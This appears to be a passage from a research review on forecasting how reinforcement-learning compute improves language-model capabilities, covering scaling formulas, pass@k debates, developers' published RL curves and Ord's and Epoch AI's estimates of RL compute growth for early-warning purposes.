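
Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause in the strategies the models used. They had Qwen answer 240 questions sixteen times each, before and after RL on mathematics, and used a language model to label the main strategy of each answer. For one programming question, some answers searched a sorted list and others compared every pair of numbers.

After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the starting model's sixteen answers to the same question. This doesn't show that RL created those strategies, since sixteen attempts can easily miss a strategy that the starting model rarely uses.

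The team then built a simplified mathematical model in which the network answers in two stages, first picking a strategy from a fixed list and then carrying it out. RL raises the probability of strategies that work on the training problems. This change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the network represents that problem similarly to the training problems.

Under these assumptions, prolonged RL provably leaves the model choosing only among the strategies that the training problems favour most, in the same relative proportions as before. The score on the new problem can rise if some of those strategies work on it, but if none do, the model forgets how to solve it. This explains how one training run can improve some skills and damage others, and why the outcome depends on which strategies the starting model already tended to use.

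The same argument applies to pass@k. With 1,024 attempts, the score depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand tries, and RL can make these rare successes more or less frequent without teaching the model a new strategy. After RL on mathematics, Qwen's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 fell from 90% to 83% because it no longer solved two problems that the starting model had solved three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. The drop was not statistically significant in Cheng and colleagues' test.

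### Why both shapes fit the same process

Their scaling proof applies this model to a single training problem and proceeds in four steps.

1. After an early phase, the model carries out every working strategy equally well, and its skill at doing so stops changing. Within the working strategies, and within the failing ones, it chooses each with equal probability. Only one number still changes, the probability u that the model picks a working strategy.
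2. RL raises u at a rate proportional to [u(1 − u)]². Progress is slow at first because the model rarely samples a working strategy, and slow near the end because few failures remain to learn from.
3. On each benchmark problem, the probability of choosing one of these strategies rises with u, faster where the problem more closely resembles the training problem. The benchmark score is an average over such problems.
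4. While u moves from a value a to a value b, some saturating curve and some log-linear curve both stay close to the benchmark score. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square of b − a, so halving the interval cuts it to about a quarter.

The proof guarantees nothing outside the interval from a to b. Many other processes would also produce near-agreement inside it, because any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. A good local fit is therefore weak evidence about compute levels far outside the interval, since a developer would see one whether the run was about to flatten or to keep climbing for another factor of ten.

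Even the local guarantee is looser in places than the paper's main text suggests. Cheng and colleagues write in the main text that the error bounds stay below 1% for intervals of up to 30 points. But for the interval from u = 0.65 to u = 0.95, their appendix gives bounds of 4.9 points for the saturating curve and 1.75 points for the log-linear one.

The proof's assumptions are also far from a real training run. The proof uses one problem, while the experiments used 48,000, and it treats elapsed training time as compute. It also requires that RL improve the score on every benchmark problem. In the experiments, RL on mathematics lowered Qwen's score on six of the 14 outside benchmarks, so the proof does not cover those skills.

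The equation in step 2 implies that growth eventually slows. If u starts at 10%, it takes as long to reach 50% as to go from 50% to 90%, and then about seven times as long to go from 90% to 99%. A log-linear curve must therefore fail at some point in this model. When it fails depends on how close u already is to 1, which a developer cannot observe directly or infer from the early scores. Cheng and colleagues conclude that longer forecasts need separate validation.

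### Forecasting real runs from their first fifth

A broader test suggests that early RL curves are hard to extend in practice. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 150 logged RL runs from more than twenty public repositories, with varied rewards, algorithms and training lengths. Each forecaster received the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest, so the furthest predictions extended to five times the observed length.

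Skill measures how much a method improves on the simplest forecast, which repeats the last observed value. A skill of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect prediction. On the 133 RL runs whose scores changed after the observed part, the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison reached 0.13, so its typical error was only about 13% smaller than the error from assuming no further change. The best curve-fitting method reached 0.62 on the smoother loss curves of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

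The comparison is somewhat unfair to RL forecasting, because many of these curves were noisy rewards logged during training, whereas Khatri and colleagues fitted averaged held-out scores from stable recipes. But a developer who wants a long lead time has to forecast from an early part of the run, which is the condition Zhao and colleagues tested.

Information from outside the curve improved the forecasts. The best language model, which also received the run's settings, description and excerpts of its code, reached a skill of 0.43 on the RL runs. About a third of its advantage over the curve fitters came from the description and code. For example, a curve may start flat only because the developer is still raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. A forecaster who knows the schedule won't mistake this for a plateau.

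In a separate set of runs that the team trained itself, a change in the code took effect only after the first 20% of training. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point identified the eventual winner in 46% of the pairs, which is about chance. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ordered all 36 pairs correctly from a written description of the change. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

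## How the starting model changes the gain

The forecasts so far extended a run from its own early scores, which a developer doesn't have before starting RL on a new model. The previous model's curve may be a poor substitute, because a larger or better-pretrained starting model can change all four numbers in the saturating formula. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger Scout model passed the 8B model's score with one-sixth of the RL compute the 8B model used, so a warning based on the 8B curve would have come much too late for Scout. Several teams have therefore looked for measurements of the starting model that predict the gain before RL begins.

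### Thirty-six chess runs

Shen and colleagues chose chess because the same sweep on large language models would have cost too much. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. For four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, they took models with different amounts of pretraining, gave each the same supervised fine-tuning, and then ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This produced 36 runs.

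The team summarised each run with a log-linear curve, defined by the score at a reference 10²⁰ FLOP of RL compute and the slope, which is the gain in pass@1 from each tenfold increase in that compute. They measured both on 554 puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

The loss on held-out human games at the end of pretraining predicted the score after RL very well. The size of the rank correlation between them rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL compute to 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 means that both measures put the runs in exactly the same order. Pretraining loss accounted for 98% of the variation in scores at the reference compute, but only 70% before RL. The slope grew with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84).

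The team combined the two relations in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

f(L) = a + b·e^(−cL)

g(N, T) = p + q·log₁₀ T + s·log₁₀ N

C is RL compute in FLOP, L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The function f sets the level of the curve and g sets its slope. If the model has not been trained yet, the developer first predicts L from N and T using the Chinchilla law.

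In the team's fits, each tenfold increase in RL compute added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more when the model had ten times the pretraining tokens, and 0.4 to 1.4 points more when it had ten times the parameters. A better-pretrained model therefore has a higher curve that also climbs faster. A developer who only moved the old curve up to match the new model's first scores would underestimate the gain.

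### How well the chess formula predicts new models

Shen and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out some runs, refitting it to the others, and predicting the missing scores. They also predicted scores for four runs at two sizes that the formula had never been fitted to.

| Runs to predict | Pretraining loss | Typical error in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | Measured | 1.0 |
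| One run at a time | Predicted from size and tokens | 1.9 |
| All runs of one size, average over four sizes | Predicted | 2.4 |
| All runs of the largest size, 680 million parameters | Predicted | 4.8 |
| Four runs at new sizes, 32 and 410 million parameters | Predicted | 2.3 |

The fourth row best matches a developer's situation, because the next model is usually larger than any before it. The team advises expecting errors at least as large as in that row for models with more than 680 million parameters.

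Suppose the slope is 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. An error of 1.9 points changes the compute needed to cross a threshold by a factor of 2.4, and an error of 4.8 points changes it by a factor of 9. With RL compute doubling every four months, those errors shift the crossing date by about five and almost thirteen months.

The formula also predicted the general level of a run's scores better than how they would change. When the team left out one run at a time and predicted its pretraining loss, the median R² within a run was −0.86. In at least half of the runs, the run's own average would have fitted better than the forecast. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs barely changed, so even a small error looks large on this measure. That is a fair defence of the formula's accuracy, but runs that barely change are also a weak test of whether it can forecast gains.

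The link between pretraining and slope weakened on easy puzzles. The 200-million and 680-million models had nearly mastered them, so their slopes were small despite extensive pretraining. The team therefore fitted the formula on harder puzzles and describes it as a local trend. On a nearly solved test, the formula would forecast gains that the model has no room to make.

Only the smallest of the four sizes trained for long enough to show a ceiling. Ten runs of the 20-million model used the same recipe and puzzles but different pretraining. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and a straight-line fit to pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the differences. Finding the larger models' ceilings would have taken about ten times more RL compute per run.

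### The best share of compute for RL

The chess results are also relevant to how much RL compute a developer will choose to use, because the best share for RL grew with the total compute budget. With a small budget, pretraining was the better use of compute because RL achieved little on a weak starting model. For the 20-million model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% of total compute. The fitted formula puts the best share at about 20% at the budget where the 50-million model becomes the best choice, and at about 28% where the 680-million model does.

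Many other divisions would have scored almost as well, so the exact percentages mean little, but the upward trend was robust. A developer who followed this trend would increase RL compute faster than total compute. If total compute grew tenfold while the RL share rose from 20% to 28%, RL compute would grow fourteenfold, and a forecast that assumed a constant share would give the warning too late.

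Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on mathematical text and saved 14 versions, trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version on worked solutions, then trained it with RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. They call this early evidence. All 14 versions were the same size, so the experiment could not test whether the formula holds for a larger language model.

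### From 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied larger language models in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They ran RL on Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They tested both the base and instruction-tuned versions and ran each configuration three times.

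They fitted the failure rate on 500 held-out problems, L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k). The slope k rises with model size N towards a limit, Kmax, and reaches half that limit when N equals N0. E(N) sets the level of each model's curve.

Tan and colleagues fitted Kmax and N0 to the models up to 32B and used them to predict the slope of the 72B model. For the base models, the fit gave a Kmax of 0.152 and an N0 of 17.4 billion parameters. The table is based on these constants and also includes the models' pass@1 after RL.

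| Parameters (billions) | Slope k | Fall in failure rate per tenfold compute | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.044 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 14 | 0.068 | 14% | 45.0% |
| 32 | 0.098 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72 (predicted slope) | 0.122 | 25% | 60.7% |

They report that the predicted slope closely matched the 72B model's actual progress. But they have no formula for E(N), so the small models' results can predict how fast the 72B model's failure rate will fall but not where it will start. The developer has to begin training the large model to find its starting rate. In the chess study, pretraining loss gave the starting level.

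Tan and colleagues also do not give the forecast error in points. They report that every fit had an R² above 0.99 and that scores from repeated Qwen runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.5 points. The Qwen3 forecasts in the previous section showed that a close fit is weak evidence about later scores.

The formula has no ceiling below a perfect score, although predicted progress is slow. At the slope predicted for the 72B model, halving the failure rate takes almost 300 times the compute. The formula is therefore better suited to forecasting gains from moderate increases in compute than to estimating a run's final score.

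At equal compute, the 32B model initially did better than the 72B model, but the 72B model later overtook it. The 32B model had completed more training steps with the same number of operations, because the 72B model needs more than twice as many operations to process each token. A developer who compared the two in a short trial would have wrongly judged the 32B model stronger and underestimated the 72B model's eventual performance.

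In an appendix, Tan and colleagues also forecast the rest of a run by fitting an S-shaped formula to its first 30% of steps. The curves closely matched the remaining steps for models from 3B to 72B, a much better result than the curve-fitting methods achieved on Zhao and colleagues' 150 mixed runs. The difference is probably due largely to the data, since Tan and colleagues used one recipe and one kind of task throughout and scored all their models on the same held-out problems.

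The formula fit Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B just as closely, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the scaling depends on the optimisation process rather than the particular model family. But the constant Kmax for compute was 0.074 to 0.089 for Llama, against 0.128 to 0.144 for the comparable Qwen models. At these values, ten times the compute cuts the failure rate by about 15% for the 70B Llama model and about 21% for the 72B Qwen model. A developer who changes model family can therefore keep the formula but has to measure its constants again.

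The two studies' compute figures can't be compared directly. Tan and colleagues count 6 operations per parameter per token, which covers the update, while Shen and colleagues count 10, which also covers generation and a reference model.

### Why pass@k could predict gains

Size and pretraining loss describe the whole model, but a safety team is usually interested in one skill. A developer can test that skill directly before RL by having the starting model attempt each task many times.

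Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 10%. One always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With 64 attempts per problem, the first still solves 10% of the problems and the second solves 99.9%. A model learns from RL only through problems it sometimes solves, so the second model can gain much more from it than the first.

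Some experiments support this reasoning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that starting models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after RL, and suggested measuring pass@k before RL as a low-compute test of whether RL will be worthwhile. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites work by Kang and colleagues in which models with high scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up with worse results after RL, while pass@k at large k was a much better predictor. Pass@k also gives much of the same information as pretraining loss. In the chess models before RL, loss accounted for 77% of the variation in pass@1 and 89% in pass@16.

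Whether pass@k also limits what RL can achieve is a matter of dispute.

### Yue and colleagues: RL makes existing solutions more likely

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RL at increasing numbers of attempts. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B and an 8B Llama model on six benchmarks. The paper also covers programming and problems with images.

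In every comparison, the RL models led with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts (k) reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B starting model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two RL models known for strong results on AIME 2024 led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but also fell behind as k increased.

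A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

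Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones. On AIME 2024, the starting model also solved nearly all the problems the RL model solved. In one of their own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

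They also treated the starting model's pass@256 as an upper bound on the RL model's pass@1. On held-out competition problems, models trained with six different RL algorithms all fell about 43 points short of this bound. On this reading, even a run that has levelled off may be far below what its starting model would allow, and a better algorithm could improve it much further.

Later tests on other models support this, at least for short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B Qwen model got wrong before RL and right after it. It reports that the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a Qwen3-14B run in which 200 steps of RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. One run is weak evidence for the paper's unqualified claim that RL "does not expand"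 what a model can do.

### ProRL and the evidence for new solutions

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged RL training uncovers reasoning strategies that the starting model cannot reach even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had found that quadrupling the attempts per problem in training raised pass@k slightly, but they did not settle whether much more RL would eventually let the trained model overtake the starting model.

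Training length can explain part of the disagreement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that short RL mostly brings out existing skill, while sustained RL can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

Training before RL also affects the gain. Bansal and colleagues ran RL on the same partly pretrained model with and without supervised fine-tuning first. Without fine-tuning, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, it mainly concentrated the model on answers it already favoured. This contradicts Yue and colleagues less than it might seem, because they also ran RL directly on base models for mathematics, and in many of their comparisons the base model overtook the RL-trained model only beyond 32 attempts.

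Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a new capability. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, RL on easy puzzles mostly reinforced correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that previously had a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong ones. A move with a 4% probability has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would class it as something the starting model could already do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) credits RL with new knowledge only if the starting model finishes eight attempts and fails them all. But a model that succeeds once in twenty tries fails eight in a row two-thirds of the time, so this rule can credit RL with something the starting model could already do occasionally.

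If RL only concentrated probability on answers the starting model already favoured, a developer could imitate it without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites Karan and Du, who came close to RL's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems by sampling from a sharpened version of a starting model's distribution. Shen and colleagues tried a similar transformation on one chess model, but the best single degree of sharpening accounted for only 17% of the change made by 750 steps of RL, so concentration alone describes that run poorly.

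Controlled tasks give stronger evidence that RL can build new solutions. Qu describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models two functions, f and g, but never showed them the combination f(g(x)). The models learned the combination through RL and could use it in new settings. Cheng and colleagues also found that RL raised pass@1024 on BoxNet, which shows that the starting model's score over many attempts does not always limit what RL can achieve.

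### Reading a future gain from pass@k

On either view, a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k is a warning sign. If a starting model breaks into a test system once in 200 attempts, RL on similar tasks could plausibly make it succeed reliably. The developer can measure this gap before using any RL compute.

The two views differ on tasks that the starting model never solves. If Yue and colleagues are right, a very low pass@k at large k means that RL alone is unlikely to produce the skill, and the developer can concentrate on other risks, but if Liu and colleagues are right, a long enough RL run could still produce it.

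Even on the first view, a score of zero doesn't rule out a gain from RL. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an RL run that makes 10,000 attempts at such tasks would find about 29 successes to learn from. Qu makes the general point that what a starting model can reach depends on how many attempts it gets. The k in the test should therefore grow with the RL compute the developer plans to use.

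Qu proposes testing the component skills of a task as well as the whole task. In experiments with three small language models, some could carry out every step of a task but never produced a complete solution during RL, and did not improve. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, they occasionally succeeded, and RL then produced large gains. A developer who recorded a pass@k of zero for such a model could see the skill appear after a small change to the fine-tuning data, even if the RL compute used in the forecast stayed the same.

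## What developers' published curves show

The chess and mathematics studies used far less compute than the largest AI companies do. Those companies carry out the runs that matter most for an early warning, but they have published very few RL curves. OpenAI released one for o1 and another for o3, and Meta released a small set for its Muse Spark model. Outside analysts have drawn large conclusions from these curves, including forecasts that fast growth in RL compute would soon end.

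### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

OpenAI published its first RL curve in September 2024, when it announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The post plots o1's pass@1 on AIME against the compute used for RL training and, separately, against the compute used to answer. The points rise steadily in both plots, and OpenAI concluded that o1 "consistently improves" with more of either.

OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. The axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such plots look like healthy progress at first glance, although steady gains in the score require exponentially more compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, worked out that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025)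 reproduces a later OpenAI version of the plots with relative numbers that confirm this range.

The o3 curve appeared in OpenAI's launch video in April 2025. It plots AIME scores against training compute, with o1 covering three orders of magnitude and o3 covering one more. Scores rise from about 26% to about 88%. Epoch AI reported that the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the chart, and inferred that the axis counts only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about a quarter of the problems. A model with so little total compute, including pretraining, would probably have failed at AIME.

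Neither chart has enough detail for forecasting. OpenAI does not state whether the points come from one run or several, whether the training recipe stayed the same, or how long the model could reason. The o1 training plot ends near 66%, but the same announcement reports 74% for o1 on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. OpenAI does not explain the gap, but it measured the 74% at its maximum inference setting, so longer reasoning might account for it.

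The step from o1 to o3 also combines several changes. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had raised training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude, and it also trained o3 to use tools. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to the larger scale of RL. He may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this from a chart that joins two different models in one line.

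### Meta's charts for Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) plots pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks against RL compute, measured in training steps. Meta describes the growth of both as log-linear. Another plot shows accuracy on held-out tasks, which also rose smoothly. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning, and that the gains "predictably generalize" to tasks it had not seen.

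The evidence for diversity is thin. Meta measured pass@16 on tasks the model had trained on, which is weak evidence about new tasks. Sixteen attempts could also be too few to reveal a loss of diversity, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments, starting models often overtook their RL-trained versions only after many more.

Meta supports the word "predictable" with a smooth curve. Unlike Khatri and colleagues, it does not report using early scores to forecast later ones and then checking the forecast.

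Training steps are also an imperfect measure of compute for this model. Meta penalised long reasoning during RL, which caused what it calls a phase transition on AIME and some other tests. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again as its scores rose further. The compute per step therefore probably changed during the run, so the growth may be log-linear in steps but not in compute.

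OpenAI and Meta published these charts to present new models. They chose the test, the run and the range of compute, and they had little reason to show a run that stalled or collapsed, as several recipes did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Ord notes that companies often treat the training curves of their best models as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how typical the published ones are. The charts are good evidence that more RL kept raising some scores over the range shown, but much weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase in compute. None plots a dangerous skill. Meta tested the finished Muse Spark for skills relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its announcement contains no curve of those skills against RL compute.

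### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL compute

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) derives a general estimate of RL scaling from OpenAI's charts. In the two o1 plots, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Because the RL line is about half as steep, Ord calculates that RL compute would have to grow about 10,000 times to move the score from 20% to 80%. He finds a similar slope in the o3 chart, where a 10,000-fold increase took the score from 26% to 88%.

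Because the compute axis is logarithmic, a line half as steep needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. With an RL line half as steep as the inference line, a hundredfold increase in RL compute gives the same gain as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and a tenfold increase in RL compute matches about a threefold increase in inference compute.

Ord checks this exchange rate against other OpenAI charts. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, so o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match it, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and on GPQA Diamond. This would fit the exchange rate if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but Ord assumes that figure, so the GPT-5 comparison cannot confirm the rate.

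He then compares RL with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that inference compute would have to increase about 1,000-fold to give the same benefit. He again doubles the orders of magnitude, from three to six, which implies a millionfold increase in RL compute for one such jump. This is the weakest step because it compounds the uncertainty of two rough exchange rates.

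Scaling RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started from such a small base. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from two to eleven times the pretraining compute. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In October he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL compute before further scaling would greatly raise total training compute, and in the November version he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

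### How much the 10,000-fold figure can bear

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL compute for tasks a model can already solve. But it advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord estimated slopes from a small number of data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see.

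The table recalculates the increase in RL compute needed to raise AIME scores from 20% to 80%, first with a straight line and then with the saturating formula, using a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

| Chart | Rise read from the chart | Straight line | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 training plot | 33% to 66% over 100 times the compute | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o1 and o3 launch chart | 26% to 88% over 10,000 times the compute | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

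Ord's figure is thus near the top of the range, but the order of magnitude doesn't depend much on the shape of the curve. The figure is a fair summary of these two models' past performance on this one test, but whether it applies to other recipes and skills is much less certain.

**The algorithm changes the slope.** Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which their recipe produced a slope more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable tests. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold requirement to a hundredfold one. Epoch AI acknowledges that those experiments used much less compute than o1. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of its costs, and that algorithms, tasks and environments have probably improved considerably since.

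Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves have an exponent of about 2, which means a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with only four times the compute. The saturating fits to OpenAI's charts have exponents of about 0.3. The two sets of curves probably describe different things. Khatri and colleagues followed single runs over a fixed set of problems until performance flattened, whereas OpenAI's launch chart covers two models and may reflect new tasks and methods as well as more compute. A developer therefore can't use the slope from one setting in the other.

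With access to a programming tool, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME and o4-mini scored 99.5%, which leaves almost no room for further gains on the test. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools. The slope that Ord measured comes from the middle of the scale, where a bounded test is most sensitive to compute. A harder test could have a different slope, or show no progress at all at the compute levels where AIME scores were improving quickly. AIME also resembles the checkable mathematics problems that developers use for RL, so it could overstate how much RL compute improves skills further from the training tasks.

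**RL and inference are not interchangeable.** If a model never solves a task, letting it reason for longer may not help. Epoch AI argues that RL lets a model do some tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference compute. For these tasks, an exchange rate between RL and inference compute is meaningless. This matters for safety because the most worrying skill may be one the current model lacks entirely.

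Even where the exchange rate applies, part of the gain from RL comes through longer answers. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) estimated that part for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model. He drew a line through its scores at different answer lengths and assumed that an earlier Sonnet model was its starting model. The gap between the line and the earlier model's lower score is the gain from RL at equal answer length. The rest comes from longer answers.

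| Benchmark | Gain at equal answer length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition mathematics | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, contest mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares come from one company and cover one step, from a model without reasoning training to one with it. Ord notes that he could not test the change between two generations of reasoning models, which would be more useful for forecasting. The result still suggests that under a short length limit, most of the gain from RL would not show until the developer raised the limit.

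Longer answers could also explain why RL looks so inefficient when plotted against compute. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of the steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute gives only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic compute axis. A developer who kept answers short could get a steeper curve with no change in the value of each step, and a warning based on the old slope would come too late.

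Epoch AI also disputes how long the cost of inference would limit users. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. A dangerous skill that costs $50,000 per use when a developer first measures it might therefore cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later, with no further RL on the original model.

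### Epoch AI's forecast from the compute side

Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion in May 2025 without using the slope of any curve. It considered how long developers could keep increasing RL compute as fast as OpenAI had between o1 and o3, when it grew tenfold in about four months. Total training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and RL compute could grow faster than this only while it was a small part of the total.

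Epoch AI didn't know how much compute o1 or o3 had used, so it drew on estimates for other models. It put DeepSeek-R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra's at about 10²³ FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on RL but were working quickly to scale it up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

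These figures give a rough date for when RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs. If RL compute started at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and grew tenfold every four months, while the largest runs started at 10²⁶ FLOP and grew fourfold a year, it would catch up in about eleven months. If it started a thousand times below the largest runs, it would take about fifteen months. Epoch AI concluded that the fast growth in RL compute might end within a year or so, and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

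For an early warning, the change of pace matters more than the exact date. Suppose the danger point is at eight times present RL compute. A developer would have less than four months to prepare if RL compute grew tenfold every four months, and eighteen months if it grew fourfold a year. A developer that scheduled its safeguards for the slower rate while RL compute was still growing at the faster one would be more than a year late.

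Epoch AI listed reasons it might be wrong. A shortage of suitable problems could stop RL scaling earlier, and experiments could add heavily to the cost of the final run. In the other direction, better data and algorithms might have produced most of the progress, in which case reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

### RL's share of training compute

Developers have published too little to show when, or whether, RL caught up with pretraining. The table sets out the available figures.

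| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from the technical report |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 GPU-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% | Nvidia's GPU-hours, converted by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
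| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not published | About equal | Ord's reading of xAI's launch chart |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Measured in steps | Not published | Meta's announcement |

The two DeepSeek figures differ by a factor of five. They describe sister models and use different units, but Epoch AI's estimate also looks too high. Epoch AI assumed that the RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and even if every one had reached the final limit of 65,536 tokens, the total would have been about 350 billion. If R1's share was much smaller than 20%, RL compute had more room to grow than Epoch AI's figure implies.

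The small shares for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra leave out RL compute that other companies had already used. Before RL, the two models trained on worked solutions written by other reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 respectively, so part of their skill came from the RL used to train those models. Epoch AI notes that Llama-Nemotron Ultra's scores were comparable to those of DeepSeek-R1 and o1. A developer or regulator who tracked only the compute in its own RL stage would have badly underestimated its capability.

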